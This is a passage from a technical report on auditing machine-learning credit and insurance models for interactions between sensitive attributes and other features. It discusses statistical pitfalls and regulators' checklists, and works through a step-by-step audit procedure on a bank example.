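The interactions and the gap shrank together, as we would expect if the interactions had caused the gap. But the repair also suppresses the main effects of gender and race, and does so more directly. It works on artificial rows in which age and everything else is missing, so it never directly penalizes a joint effect of gender and age at any real age. A network that lost only its main effects might have shown the same improvement in true positive rates.

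The heatmaps also show that as the interactions with gender and race faded, new interactions between grades and part-time or full-time status became stronger. Kokhlikyan and colleagues present this as a sign of how the repair reorganises the network. The change may be harmless, but full-time status was the feature that had interacted with race. If it also differs between racial groups, the network may have rebuilt part of the old pattern from permitted columns. One could check by predicting race from grades and full-time status together, and then testing whether the new interactions lower any group's scores.

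### Searching for decisions that flip

Software engineers test fairness by looking for rows whose predicted class changes when only S changes. In these rows, the flip difference is large enough to move the score across the threshold. Programs called generators search for such rows by altering the rows of a test set.

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) tries to improve the search by pairing S with one related feature. Its method, CausalFT, fits a causal graph to the training data and picks the feature with the strongest estimated causal link to S and the outcome. The generator can then start from pairs of rows that differ on S, on that feature, or on both. This loosens the usual definition of discrimination during the search only. Many of the pairs it finds don't meet the usual definition, so CausalFT tries to match their rows with others that differ only on S. The final count includes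 only rows that pass this check.

The researchers tested 18 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute with six generators, four models and three measures of fairness, for 1,296 cases in total. CausalFT did significantly better than the generator alone in 1,209 of them, or 93%. For example, on Dutch census data with gender as the sensitive attribute, one generator alone found 3,020 discriminatory rows among 10,000 in a six-layer network, and it found 3,440 with CausalFT. The three measures all come from the same generated rows, so the cases overlap heavily and 1,296 overstates the amount of independent evidence.

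The results for logistic regression count against reading this as evidence that bias in networks sits in interactions between S and its partner. For age in the German credit data, CausalFT raised the share of discriminatory rows that one generator found in a logistic regression from 0.157 to 0.178. This 13% gain is about the same as the 14% in the Dutch example, even though the logistic regression is additive in log-odds.

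The partner feature's main effect can explain such a gain without any interaction. Suppose switching S raises the log-odds by 0.4 for every row. The decision then flips only for rows within 0.4 below the threshold. If the partner feature has a large effect on the score, trying more of its values will put more rows in that band, so the search will find more flips.

CausalFT's method for choosing the partner doesn't measure interactions either. It compares the estimated effects of setting S and of setting the other feature, and weights the difference by how strongly the two features are linked. It never estimates the effect of setting both at once, and it uses the training data, not the trained model. For gender in Adult, it picks the family relationship column, which includes the values "husband" and "wife" and is therefore an obvious proxy for sex, whether or not the two interact. Choosing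 the partner this way worked better than choosing it by correlation in 64% of cases and made no clear difference in about a third.

More direct evidence comes from the maps behind the researchers' earlier finding that age interacts mainly with marital status in Adult. Each map shows a network's predicted probability for every combination of S and another feature, averaged over the remaining columns. Education, by contrast, affected the prediction in much the same way at every age. The maps are good evidence that an ordinarily trained network's probabilities contain sensitive interactions. But they use the probability scale, where features can appear to interact even if their effects simply add in log-odds. They also don't measure how much of any gap between age groups the interaction causes.

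The paper's tables also allow a comparison that its authors don't discuss. One of the generators, SG, does not look inside the model at all, so it searches all four kinds of model on fairly equal terms. For gender in Adult, without CausalFT, these are the shares of discriminatory rows that it found:

| Model | Share of generated rows |
|---|---|
| Six-layer neural network | 0.241 |
| Five-layer neural network | 0.226 |
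| Logistic regression | 0.150 |
| Random forest | 0.139 |

The networks changed their decisions with gender about one and a half times as often as logistic regression did. The random forest can also learn interactions, but it changed its decisions slightly less often than logistic regression, which suggests that this ability doesn't explain the difference. The networks may instead have had larger main effects of gender or scored more of the generated rows close to the threshold.

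All these shares refer to rows that a program generated while searching for biased decisions. A share of 0.241 therefore doesn't mean that 24.1% of real applicants would get a different decision if their recorded gender were switched. Estimating that would require switching S in a random sample of real applications and counting how many decisions change.

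## Why interactions are harder to audit than single features

An auditor can check a model with 50 columns one feature at a time by drawing 50 plots. Checking interactions means examining many more combinations of features, and the usual summaries can hide the bias the auditor is looking for. An audit that needs data on real outcomes also has fewer rows for each combination.

### The number of combinations

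A table with 50 columns has 1,225 pairs of columns, 49 of which contain S, and an auditor could look through 49 plots in an afternoon. But an interaction may involve three features, as when part-time work lowers women's scores in cities and raises them in the countryside. S appears in 49 × 48 / 2 = 1,176 triples.

If the developer has deleted S, the auditor has no obvious place to start. The network may have inferred sex from two other columns, as in the earlier example of nurses who have taken parental leave. The 49 remaining columns form 1,176 pairs, and each pair could interact with any of the other 47 columns, so there are 55,272 candidate interactions. If the network needs three columns to infer sex, there are 847,504. An auditor who knows each applicant's sex from another source can add it as a column and check only 49 interactions, but many lenders and insurers don't record the attributes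 they are supposed to ignore.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate their work, publishes a guide to reviewing certain regression models. The guide, *Appendix B-RGLM* (2024), notes that the number of possible interactions grows far more quickly than the number of variables, and that analysing each one "can be unwieldy". As a rule of thumb, it advises regulators to ask why the insurer included the interactions it did, not why it left out others.

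A regulator can sensibly ask about the interactions included in a regression, because someone has to add each one, but a neural network has no short list of included interactions to ask about.

### False alarms

Suppose an auditor has data on outcomes and tests all 49 pairs for an interaction at the 5% level. Each test of an interaction that doesn't exist then has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If none of the 49 exists, the auditor should expect 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

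1 − 0.95⁴⁹ = 0.92

With all 1,225 pairs, the expected number is 61.

Reporting only the strongest result doesn't help. In half of all such audits, the strongest of the 49 pairs would have a p-value below 0.014 even though no interaction exists. Someone who saw only that pair would take it for fairly good evidence of an interaction. The NAIC gives a similar warning about insurers that try 1,000 similar variables and keep the best one.

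An auditor can also produce false alarms unintentionally. The statistics blog Data Colada describes researchers who fail to find an effect, split their sample at the median age of participants' fathers, and get a significant interaction. According to the blog, such practices are probably the most common reason so many published studies of interactions seem to have worked.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 49 pairs, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.001, which means the estimate has to be about 3.3 standard errors from zero instead of 2. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real interaction, the auditor needs about 2.2 times as many rows for 49 pairs and about 3.1 times as many for 1,225 pairs. An auditor who can't get more rows has fewer false alarms but misses more real interactions.

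### Summaries that average an interaction away

A partial dependence curve can be flat because opposite effects cancel. Antonio notes in lecture slides on insurance pricing that these single-feature plots can hide interactions. Many auditors therefore also use Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) describes the Shapley value as an average over orderings. In a table, an applicant's features can be revealed one at a time, in random order. Each new feature changes the expected score, which is averaged over the features still unknown. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

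In the earlier model, younger women and older men score 0.3, older women and younger men score 0.7, and each group contains a quarter of the applicants. For a younger woman, the expected score starts at 0.5. Learning her sex first leaves it at 0.5, because women average 0.5. Learning her age first also leaves it at 0.5, and learning her sex then lowers it to 0.3. The Shapley value of sex is the average of the two changes from learning her sex, 0 and −0.2, which is −0.1. The same calculation gives +0.1 for older women and younger men, and −0.1 for older men.

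Here is that model next to one that ignores both features and one in which sex has only a main effect:

| | Ignores sex | Main effect of sex | Sex and age jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's scores, younger and older | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Men's scores, younger and older | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Partial dependence, men minus women | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average Shapley value of sex, everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
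| Average Shapley value of sex, women only | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Average absolute Shapley value of sex | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average over everyone is zero for all three models, so it doesn't distinguish them. The average among women detects the main effect but not the interaction. Only the absolute values show that sex matters in the third model, but they don't distinguish that model from the second.

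The average absolute values also don't identify which feature interacts with the sensitive attribute. Age also has an average of 0.1 in the third model. But if the model added 0.1 for applicants with high incomes and subtracted 0.1 for an equal number with low incomes, income would have the same average, even though it doesn't interact with any other feature.

Ruess recommends measures based on variance, which can't cancel because squares are never negative. The scores in the third model have a variance of 0.04, and sex explains none of it on its own. The total Sobol index, which counts every term that involves sex, assigns it the full 0.04. The Shapley effect, which divides shared variance equally, assigns it 0.02. Either number would alert an auditor, but the auditor couldn't tell from it that sex interacts with age or that younger women are among those who lose.

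One can also divide the gap between groups, rather than individual predictions, among features. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) gives each feature a signed contribution, and these contributions sum to the gap. In census data on income, most of the paper's measures indicate that age and weekly hours disadvantage women, while marital status disadvantages men.

Shapley values improve on partial dependence by taking every possible interaction into account, but they divide each interaction among the features involved. With 50 features, an exact calculation covers about 10¹⁵ combinations of features and returns only 50 numbers, one per feature. The number for hours worked could therefore come from an interaction with sex, or from women working fewer hours in a model that treats everyone's hours alike.

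Because that computation is slow, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also use faster measures, including the Equal Surplus value. It credits each feature with the effect it has alone and divides the remainder equally among all features. Adding 48 irrelevant columns to the third model would split a younger woman's −0.2 into −0.004 for each of the 50 columns, so sex and age would get the same value as the irrelevant columns.

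### Fewer rows for each combination

Estimates of interactions from outcome data are also noisier than estimates of single-feature effects. To see by how much, suppose half of N applicants are women and half of each sex work part-time, so each of the four cells contains N/4 people. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome within a cell. An average over n people has variance σ²/n, and when we subtract independent averages, their variances add.

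1. The main effect of part-time work, measured as the difference between part-timers and full-timers, compares two averages over N/2 people each. Its variance is 2 × σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N, so its standard error is 2σ/√N.
2. The interaction is a difference of differences, which uses four averages over N/4 people each. Its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, so its standard error is 4σ/√N.

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large as the main effect's. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reaching the same ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many rows.

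This derivation comes from the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Several of its sentences state the ratios backwards, but the formulas are right. According to the post, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When such a study finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value. So an auditor with too few rows will usually miss the interaction, and will greatly overestimate it when they do detect it.

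The factor of 16 depends on the assumption about size:

| Effect of part-time work on women | Effect on men | Main effect | Interaction | Rows needed, relative to main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12.5 | −7.5 | −10 | −5 | 16 times |
| −15 | −5 | −10 | −10 | 4 times |
| −20 | 0 | −10 | −20 | the same |

Data Colada gets compatible results from a separate calculation. If 100 people are enough to detect an effect, and the effect is 70% weaker in a second group, it takes 800 people to detect that difference.

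When there is no main effect at all, the comparison with it is meaningless, and what matters is the standard error itself. That depends mostly on the smallest cells. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 5% belong to a minority. Half of each group work part-time, and the outcome is yes or no, with about 50% yes in every cell. The variance within each cell is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the cells contain 250, 250, 4,750 and 4,750 people. The standard error of the interaction is

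√[0.25 × (1/250 + 1/250 + 1/4,750 + 1/4,750)] = 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. With groups of equal size it would be 2.0. A 95% confidence interval extends 9 points in either direction, and the interaction has to be about 13 points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect one of 5 points with the same probability, the lender would need about 66,000 applicants.

More data on the majority would hardly reduce the standard error. It would still be 4.5 points with a million extra majority applicants, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 minority applicants.

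Interactions are harder to estimate when the partner feature is unevenly distributed. If only a tenth of each group work part-time, the minority has just 50 part-timers, and the standard error rises to 7.6 points. Interactions in error rates are even harder to estimate, since a false positive rate uses only the people who would default. If these are a tenth of the applicants, and half of them work part-time, each minority cell has only 25 people. The standard error of an interaction in the false positive rate is then about 14.5 points, again assuming rates near 50%.

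### Exact answers about the model, noisy answers about its errors

This sampling error affects audits based on outcomes, but not those that query the model directly. With access to the model, an auditor can score a single applicant's row with all four combinations of sex and hours and calculate the difference of differences exactly. Doing this for 10,000 applicants and 49 partner features takes at most about two million scores. A small MLP can produce these quickly, but a large pretrained model would take much longer.

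An interaction calculated from the model's own scores can't be a false alarm in the usual sense of a chance result, because the model does score those rows that way. But almost none of the 49 interactions in a trained network will be exactly zero, so the auditor has to decide how large one must be to matter. The audit's findings apply only to this trained model, and retraining may change them.

Querying the model, however many times, doesn't show who would have repaid a loan. Suppose the queries show that part-time work lowers the approval rate by 10 points more in the minority than in the majority. The model may be accurate if minority part-timers repay less often by about the same amount; otherwise, it wrongly refuses people who would have repaid. The auditor needs repayment records to find out which is true. With 250 minority part-timers, the estimate is uncertain by 9 points either way,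 nearly as much as the difference in question, so the auditor may be unable to tell whether the model makes more mistakes about them.

### What insurance regulators ask for

US state regulators review the models that insurers use to price car and home insurance. The NAIC publishes guidance on what regulators can request from insurers. According to its *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models White Paper*, this guidance doesn't change the legal standards for approving prices.

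NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) is a separate guide for reviewing gradient-boosted trees and random forests. The items a regulator needs to begin a review include a list of variables with a rationale for each, and at least one plot for every variable, with an explanation of why the relationship is reasonable. The plots can show partial dependence or Shapley values, and NAIC cautions that partial dependence assumes the variables are independent.

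Under the guide, the regulator should obtain an explanation of the rationale and impact of "any use of interaction between variables". An insurer can comply easily if its analysts added three interactions to a regression. In a boosted tree model, however, successive splits on different features can create an interaction that nobody chose, and a tree with six levels of splits can combine up to six features. Taken literally, the request might require an explanation of thousands of interactions, but an insurer could report none by reading it as covering only deliberate choices.

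The NAIC also asks for evidence that the model fits the data. For the regression models in *Appendix B-RGLM*, this should cover individual variables, "any relevant combinations of variables" and the model as a whole. The corresponding item for tree models omits combinations. One would expect the opposite, since tree models, unlike regressions, find interactions automatically.

The more recent checklists are similar. A draft from October 2025, included in the meeting documents for NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025), describes tree-based models as able to account for "deep interactions" but again asks for one plot per variable. For ordinary regressions, several of the permitted ways to show that a variable is significant compare the full model with versions that each leave out one variable. In the model with scores of 0.3 and 0.7, leaving out either sex or age would increase the error by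 the same amount, but this would not show that the two interact.

There is also a checklist for neural networks. One of its validation items, quoted in a comment from an analyst at Minnesota's Department of Commerce, is a table that counts predicted classes against actual ones in the test data. This table gives the model's overall error rates, but the item doesn't require separate tables by group.

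To document a tree model for future audits, an insurer may submit tables of every possible combination of risk characteristics with the resulting prediction, which would cover every interaction. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, an industry group, objected that such a table is no more feasible for trees or neural networks than for regressions. With 50 yes-or-no columns, it would have about 10¹⁵ rows. The association also asked regulators to focus on validation and use rather than on the technical details of how insurers build their models.

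According to a draft manual (NAIC, 2025), NAIC's reviewers do not separately analyze disparate impact or correlation with unlawful characteristics. State regulators remain responsible for checking compliance with their own laws.

### Testing outcomes instead

A regulator can find out how a group fares by comparing its approval rates or prices with everybody else's, without a list of interactions. If an interaction lowers the group's approval rate, the comparison includes its effect, however many features it involves and whether the model uses S or proxies. Running one test per group also produces far fewer false alarms than running 49 tests.

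Since October 15, 2025, Colorado's governance rules for insurers' algorithms have covered car and health insurance as well as life insurance, as InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports. According to AAIS's *Colorado Amends 3 CCR 702-10* (2025), insurers must use quantitative tests set by the state to determine whether their use of external consumer data, and of models built on it, may result in unfair discrimination.

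A 2023 draft for life insurers, Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, shows how such a test could work:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address.
2. It fits a regression that compares each group's approval rate with that of White applicants. It may control for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy.
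3. If the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level and amounts to at least 5 percentage points, the insurer looks for the variables responsible.
4. To find them, it uses the test for proxies described earlier, adding race and ethnicity to a regression and comparing the coefficients. If the coefficient of any external data variable changes, that variable counts as unfairly discriminatory and the insurer must correct the problem.

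Comparing approval rates would easily detect the bias in the earlier model, which gave test results less weight for women and led the bank to approve 25% of men and 2% of women. It would not detect the bias in the model with scores of 0.3 and 0.7, which approves half of each sex. Comparing error rates might detect it, but only if the lender knew which refused applicants would have repaid.

The test can also miss an interaction that affects a small part of a group. Suppose a model approves minority applicants 20 percentage points less often than similar White applicants, but only if they work part-time, and a fifth of them do. The group's overall approval rate is 4 points lower, below the 5-point threshold, so the draft would require no further testing. With 10,000 applicants, 500 of them from the minority, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant either, because its standard error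 is about 2.3 points.

Using estimates of race weakens the test further. If a fifth of the people whom the insurer classifies as Black are White, and the insurer approves them as often as other White applicants, a true gap of 6 points in approval rates will be measured as 4.8 points.

Step 4 checks one variable at a time for the cause. In any real sample, adding race slightly changes nearly every coefficient, so a rule that counts any change would flag almost all external variables and can still fail to single out the right one. The draft uses a similar procedure for premiums, with a linear regression. Suppose a pricing model charges extra for a short credit history only among Black customers, and short histories are equally common in all groups. Adding race to the regression then leaves the credit history coefficient unchanged, apart from chance, because it is an average over all customers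 with or without race in the regression.

A regulator could detect these interactions by comparing groups separately among part-timers and full-timers, or among people with short and long credit histories, but would first have to know which column to split by. If they tried all 49 columns, they would again face two or three false alarms and, in a sample like the lender's, a standard error of at least 4.6 points.

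## How to audit a model for sensitive interactions

An auditor who can run a model on altered rows can measure all the model's interactions with S at once, instead of testing 49 pairs of columns. The auditor needs further steps to find which features are involved and how large a gap between groups the interactions cause.

Suppose a bank gives an auditor 1,200 applicants whom it did not use for training. The auditor searches for interactions in one half and keeps the other half for the final figures. To keep the arithmetic simple, both halves have the same make-up, with 400 men and 200 women. The model's inputs are sex, working hours, income band (A is the highest) and whether the applicant has a record of maternity leave. These are its scores:

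| | Applicants | Band A | Band B | Band C | Band D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, full-time | 320 | 73 | 59 | 51 | 38 |
| Men, part-time | 80 | 71 | 57 | 49 | 36 |
| Women, full-time | 80 | 79 | 65 | 57 | 44 |
| Women, part-time | 120 | 59 | 45 | 37 | 24 |

Each row has equal numbers of applicants in the four bands. Of the part-time women, 24 have a record of maternity leave, six in each band, and the record makes no difference to their scores.

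### 1. Fix the groups, threshold, scale and reference distribution

The auditor should write down these four choices before seeing any results. Otherwise, the auditor could pick the combination that makes the model look best or worst.

Here the auditor compares men with women, and the bank approves everyone who scores above 50. If S has more than two groups, the auditor can compare each group with a reference group. For age, they can pick two values, such as 30 and 60, and repeat the audit with other values.

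The scores are in points proportional to log-odds. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) also measures interactions on this scale when the outcome is yes or no.

The reference distribution is the set of rows the auditor averages over. In this audit it is all 600 applicants in the half being used, regardless of sex, which amounts to independent weighting. For the gaps between groups, however, the auditor compares the actual women with the actual men.

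### 2. Switch S in every row

For each applicant, the auditor computes the score with sex set to "woman" and subtracts the score with sex set to "man", leaving everything else unchanged. Write Δ(x) for this flip difference, Δ̄ for its mean over all applicants and p for the share of women. With s = 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, any model can then be written as

f(s, x) = [f(0, x) + pΔ(x)] + (s − p)Δ̄ + (s − p)(Δ(x) − Δ̄)

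The right side multiplies out to f(0, x) + sΔ(x), which is the score. The part in square brackets does not depend on the applicant's own sex. The second part is the main effect of sex, and the third contains every interaction with sex, however many features it involves. If the model has no such interaction, Δ(x) is the same for everybody and the third part is zero.

So the mean of the flip differences measures the main effect, and their spread measures all the sensitive interactions together. If sex were independent of the other columns, the variance of the third part would be p(1 − p) times the variance of Δ(x). This equals the total Sobol index minus the first-order index, which includes only what a feature explains alone. Ruess discusses both measures.

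The auditor gets these results:

| Applicants | Number | Flip difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 400 | +6 |
| Part-time, no record of maternity leave | 176 | −12 |
| Part-time, record of maternity leave | 24 | −37 |

The mean is −1, so the main effect of sex is one point. But the variance is 120, a standard deviation of about 11 points. The test needs only one extra score per applicant.

A trained network's flip differences would scatter around values like these. The auditor can judge whether the spread is large enough to matter by counting the decisions that change when sex is flipped.

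### 3. Find the partner features

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* discusses individual conditional expectation curves, which show how one row's score changes as a single feature varies. A flip difference comes from such a curve with only two points. According to the paper, these curves can show that a feature interacts with others, but not which ones. The paper's method, GADGET, uses a decision tree to split the data into regions where the curves are similar.

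For a two-valued S, an ordinary regression tree works. The auditor uses the flip difference as the outcome and all columns except S as inputs, and limits the tree to two or three levels so that it stays readable. In the example, the first split is on hours and accounts for 98 of the 120 units of variance. The second splits part-timers by maternity leave and accounts for the other 22. The tree never splits on income because the flip difference is the same in every income band.

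A tree can miss a feature that interacts with the sensitive attribute because it chooses one split at a time. Suppose the flip difference is +10 for full-timers and −10 for part-timers in cities, and the reverse in the countryside, with equal numbers of people in all four groups. Splitting on hours alone or location alone explains none of the variance in the flip difference, so the tree may make no splits. The auditor should check how much of the variance the tree explains, and try forced splits or a deeper tree if much of it remains unexplained.

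#### Two-way partial dependence

To confirm that sex interacts with hours, the auditor can set the two columns to each of their four combinations in every row and average the scores for each combination. Part-time work lowers the average by 20 points when every applicant is set to female and by 2 when every applicant is set to male, so the difference of differences is −18. With n applicants and a partner column that has m values, this takes 2mn scores, or 2,400 here.

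This gives the size and direction of the interaction in points, but it averages over all other features. In the example with cities and countryside, the difference of differences would be zero.

#### Friedman's H-statistic

The H-statistic compares the two-way partial dependence with the sum of the two one-way curves:

H² = Σᵢ [PD(sᵢ, xᵢ) − PD(sᵢ) − PD(xᵢ)]² / Σᵢ PD(sᵢ, xᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is applicant i's value of the partner feature, and each PD is a partial dependence shifted so that its average over the applicants is zero. H² is meant to be the share of the variation in the two-way curve that an additive model cannot explain. For sex and hours, H² is 0.40, so H is 0.63.

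If the partner has a different value for nearly every applicant, computing H requires about 2n² scores, or 200 million for 10,000 applicants. Auditors therefore often use a random subsample, but *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) warns that this makes the result less stable. It also notes that there are no agreed thresholds for a strong or weak interaction, and no significance test that works for every kind of model. However, *Decomposing Global Feature Effects* had already proposed a permutation-based procedure for detecting interactions.

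H can also be large for features that hardly matter. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) explains that both the numerator and the denominator are then small, so noise can produce a high ratio. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports an example using boosted trees fitted to simulated data. The data had a true interaction between x₁ and x₂, but two pairs of irrelevant features had the highest H values. The paper's own interaction measure, also based on partial dependence, identified the right pair.

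It helps to report the numerator in points as well. For sex and hours, the square root of its average is 4.1 points, which is clearly larger than noise around zero. *VINE* (2019) points out that scores like H also do not show where in a feature's range the interaction occurs, but the tree and the two-way curves do.

#### Shapley interaction indices

A Shapley interaction index measures the interaction for a single applicant. The auditor chooses a comparison applicant and writes F(T) for the score when the features in the set T have the real applicant's values and all others have the comparison's. For sex and hours, the basic quantity is

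δ(T) = F(T, sex, hours) − F(T, sex) − F(T, hours) + F(T)

An auditor compares a woman who works part-time in band B and has no record of leave with a man who works full-time in band A. δ is −18 both when T is empty (59 − 79 − 71 + 73) and when T contains income (45 − 65 − 57 + 59).

When δ(T) depends on T, the auditor has to average it. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare two ways of doing so. With k features in total and t of them in T, the sums over all sets T are:

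- Shapley interaction index: Σ δ(T) × t!(k − t − 2)!/(k − 1)!
- Shapley-Taylor index for pairs: (2/k) Σ δ(T) / C(k − 1, t), where C(k − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t features from k − 1

The two indices disagree when three or more features interact. Suppose a model has only three features, and all it does is subtract 20 points from women who work part-time in cities. If the comparison is a man who works full-time in the countryside, the Shapley interaction index assigns −10 to each of the three pairs of features, for a total of −30. The Shapley-Taylor index assigns about −6.7 to each pair, for a total of −20. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for amplifying interactions in this way, and show that it can also give them seemingly wrong signs.

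An exact calculation takes 2ᵏ scores per applicant. For larger tables, Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling random orderings of the features or restricting the calculation to the most important features. An auditor who already has the flip differences needs these indices mainly to explain individual decisions.

### 4. Discard findings that depend on combinations absent from the data

The second split in the tree separates out part-time women who have taken maternity leave. Their flip difference is −37 because the model would give a part-time man with maternity leave on his record 25 points more than other part-time men. But the data contains no such man, so training did not determine that score.

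*Decomposing Global Feature Effects* warns that partial dependence can be inaccurate for combinations like this, especially in neural networks. H fails altogether for sex and maternity leave. Its denominator uses only combinations that occur, and the two-way partial dependence is the same for all of those, so the denominator is zero. The numerator is positive, because the one-way curve for leave gives the record to 400 men. H is therefore infinite, although *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* describes it as lying between 0 and 1. (*Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* says correctly that it can exceed 1.)

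As a simple precaution, the auditor can count the men and women in each final group of the tree. Here the group with leave contains 24 women and no men, so the auditor cannot make a finding about sex there. When the data has many columns, almost every altered row is unique, so the auditor can instead check how far each one is from the nearest real applicant of the same sex.

For age, another option is an accumulated local effects curve. It adds up the effects of small changes in age, each measured on people already close to that age. This doesn't help when S has only two values, because S then can't change by a small amount.

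The auditor can also change the columns that must change along with S. Remi, the tool in *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), does this, for example by replacing "husband" with "wife" when it switches sex. In the bank's data, switching a woman to a man should also clear her record of maternity leave. Her flip difference is then −12, like that of other part-timers. The mean flip difference goes from −1 to 0, the variance falls from 120 to 72, and the number of applicants whose decision changes with their sex falls from 62 to 50.

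If an audit switches the sensitive attribute and also adjusts a column that could have stayed the same, it measures something different. Akash and colleagues test their tool on a hiring program that ignores ethnicity but uses the rank of the applicant's college. When they switch ethnicity, they also adjust the rank, because they assume ethnicity affects it. The decision changes for 2,250 of the 30,000 applicants, which shows an effect through college rank, not an interaction with ethnicity inside the program.

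Their study also shows why the tree should predict differences. A tree trained on the program's ordinary decisions reproduced them almost perfectly but found none of the 2,250 cases, while one trained on whether the decision changed found about 2,234.

However, changes in decisions are a poor outcome for identifying partner features. In the bank example, all 50 changed decisions belong to part-timers in band B. The bank refuses 30 women it would approve as men, and approves 20 men it would refuse as women. A tree trained on these changes would split on hours and income, although income doesn't interact with sex. Income only determines who is close enough to the threshold for the decision to change. So an auditor should use differences in scores to find the interaction, and changes in decisions to find the people it affects.

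### 5. Retrain with several seeds

A network's random starting weights, set by a number called the seed, affect which interactions it learns. Suppose the bank trains its network four more times with different seeds. The penalty for part-time work is 18 points larger for women than for men in the original network, and 15, 21, 14 and 17 points larger in the others. In two of the new networks the tree also splits on income, but high-earning women gain in one and lose in the other.

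The interaction with hours is therefore a stable result of this data and training method, while the one with income is probably an accident of individual runs. An accidental interaction still affects applicants if the bank uses a network that has it. But changing the data would be the wrong way to remove it, since retraining alone might be enough.

Extra seeds are not a substitute for more data, because five networks trained on the same applicants share any peculiarity of those applicants. Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-Based Tabular Deep Learning*, trained ten networks on each split of their data and used a statistical model that accounts for this shared data, because treating the ten as independent would have exaggerated the evidence. To capture both sources of variation, the auditor can ask the bank to vary the training rows as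 well as the seed. For a pretrained model such as TabPFN, the equivalent is to vary the example rows.

### 6. Remove the interaction and recompute the gaps

A strong interaction may contribute little to a gap if few people are near the threshold. To find out how much it contributes, the auditor subtracts the third part of the formula from each score:

new score = old score − (s − p)(Δ(x) − Δ̄)

With p = 1/3 and Δ̄ = 0, full-time women lose 4 points and part-time women gain 8, while full-time men gain 2 and part-time men lose 4. Everyone's flip difference then equals Δ̄, and the rest of the model is unchanged. This adjustment is a way to measure the interaction, not a recommendation to deploy the new scores.

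To calculate the equalized odds gap, suppose that 90% of applicants in band A would repay, 80% in B, 70% in C and 40% in D, regardless of their sex or hours.

| | Original | Without the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 70% | 70% |
| Women approved | 45% | 60% |
| Demographic parity gap | 25 points | 10 points |
| Difference in true positive rates | 27 points | 10 points |
| Difference in false positive rates | 20 points | 10 points |
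| Difference in mean scores | 5.6 | 3.2 |

The interaction accounts for 15 of the 25 points in the demographic parity gap. The other 10 exist because women work part-time more often and part-time work lowers everyone's score. The change comes entirely from the 30 part-time women in band B, whose score rises from 45 to 53.

The interaction accounts for 60% of the gap in approvals but only 43% of the difference in mean scores, so comparing mean scores alone would have made it look less important. If the auditor had used the flip differences without correcting the mistake about maternity leave, six more women would have been approved under the new scores, and the interaction would have appeared to account for 18 points of the gap in approvals.

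The bank now approves 400 applicants instead of 370. If it has money for only 370 loans, it must refuse 30 of the 150 applicants tied at 53. Choosing those 30 at random would lower both groups' approval rates by 5 points on average, so the gap would stay at 10 points. In other cases, limiting the number of loans can change the gap, and the auditor should then report the gap both with and without the limit.

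### 7. Report intervals from data not used in the search

The auditor found hours by looking for the feature that best explained the flip differences, so measuring its importance on the same applicants would tend to exaggerate it. The final figures should come from the half of the applicants that the auditor set aside.

The demographic parity gap there is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. Its standard error is

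√(0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) = 0.042

so a 95% interval goes from about 17 to 33 points.

The interval for the interaction's contribution is narrower because the auditor scores the same people before and after removing the interaction. The removal changes the decisions for 15% of the women and none of the men. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/200) = 0.025, which gives an interval from 10 to 20 points. If the auditor treated the two gaps as coming from different applicants, the interval would be more than twice as wide.

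The remaining gap is 10 points, with an interval from 2 to 18. The original difference in false positive rates is 20 points, with a wider interval, from about 6 to 34, because it depends on only 60 women who would default.

These formulas treat p and Δ̄ as known. The auditor can account for their uncertainty with the bootstrap, by drawing 600 applicants at random with replacement and redoing the whole calculation, perhaps a thousand times. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues derive formulas for the uncertainty of each feature's contribution to a group gap. On US census data, their results agreed with the bootstrap and took less time to compute.

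If the auditor finds no interaction, the report should state the smallest interaction the audit could have detected, since the groups may have been too small to reveal a smaller one.

### When S is not an input

If the bank has deleted the column for sex, the auditor cannot switch it, and a flip difference of zero for every applicant is not evidence of fairness. The auditor can still audit the model using a list of the applicants' sex from another source.

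The first method is to compare response curves. The auditor changes the hours in each row from full-time to part-time, records how much the score changes, and averages the results separately for the women and the men in the data. If hours have the same effect on everyone's score, the two averages are equal. For a feature with many values, the auditor can draw a separate partial dependence curve for each group.

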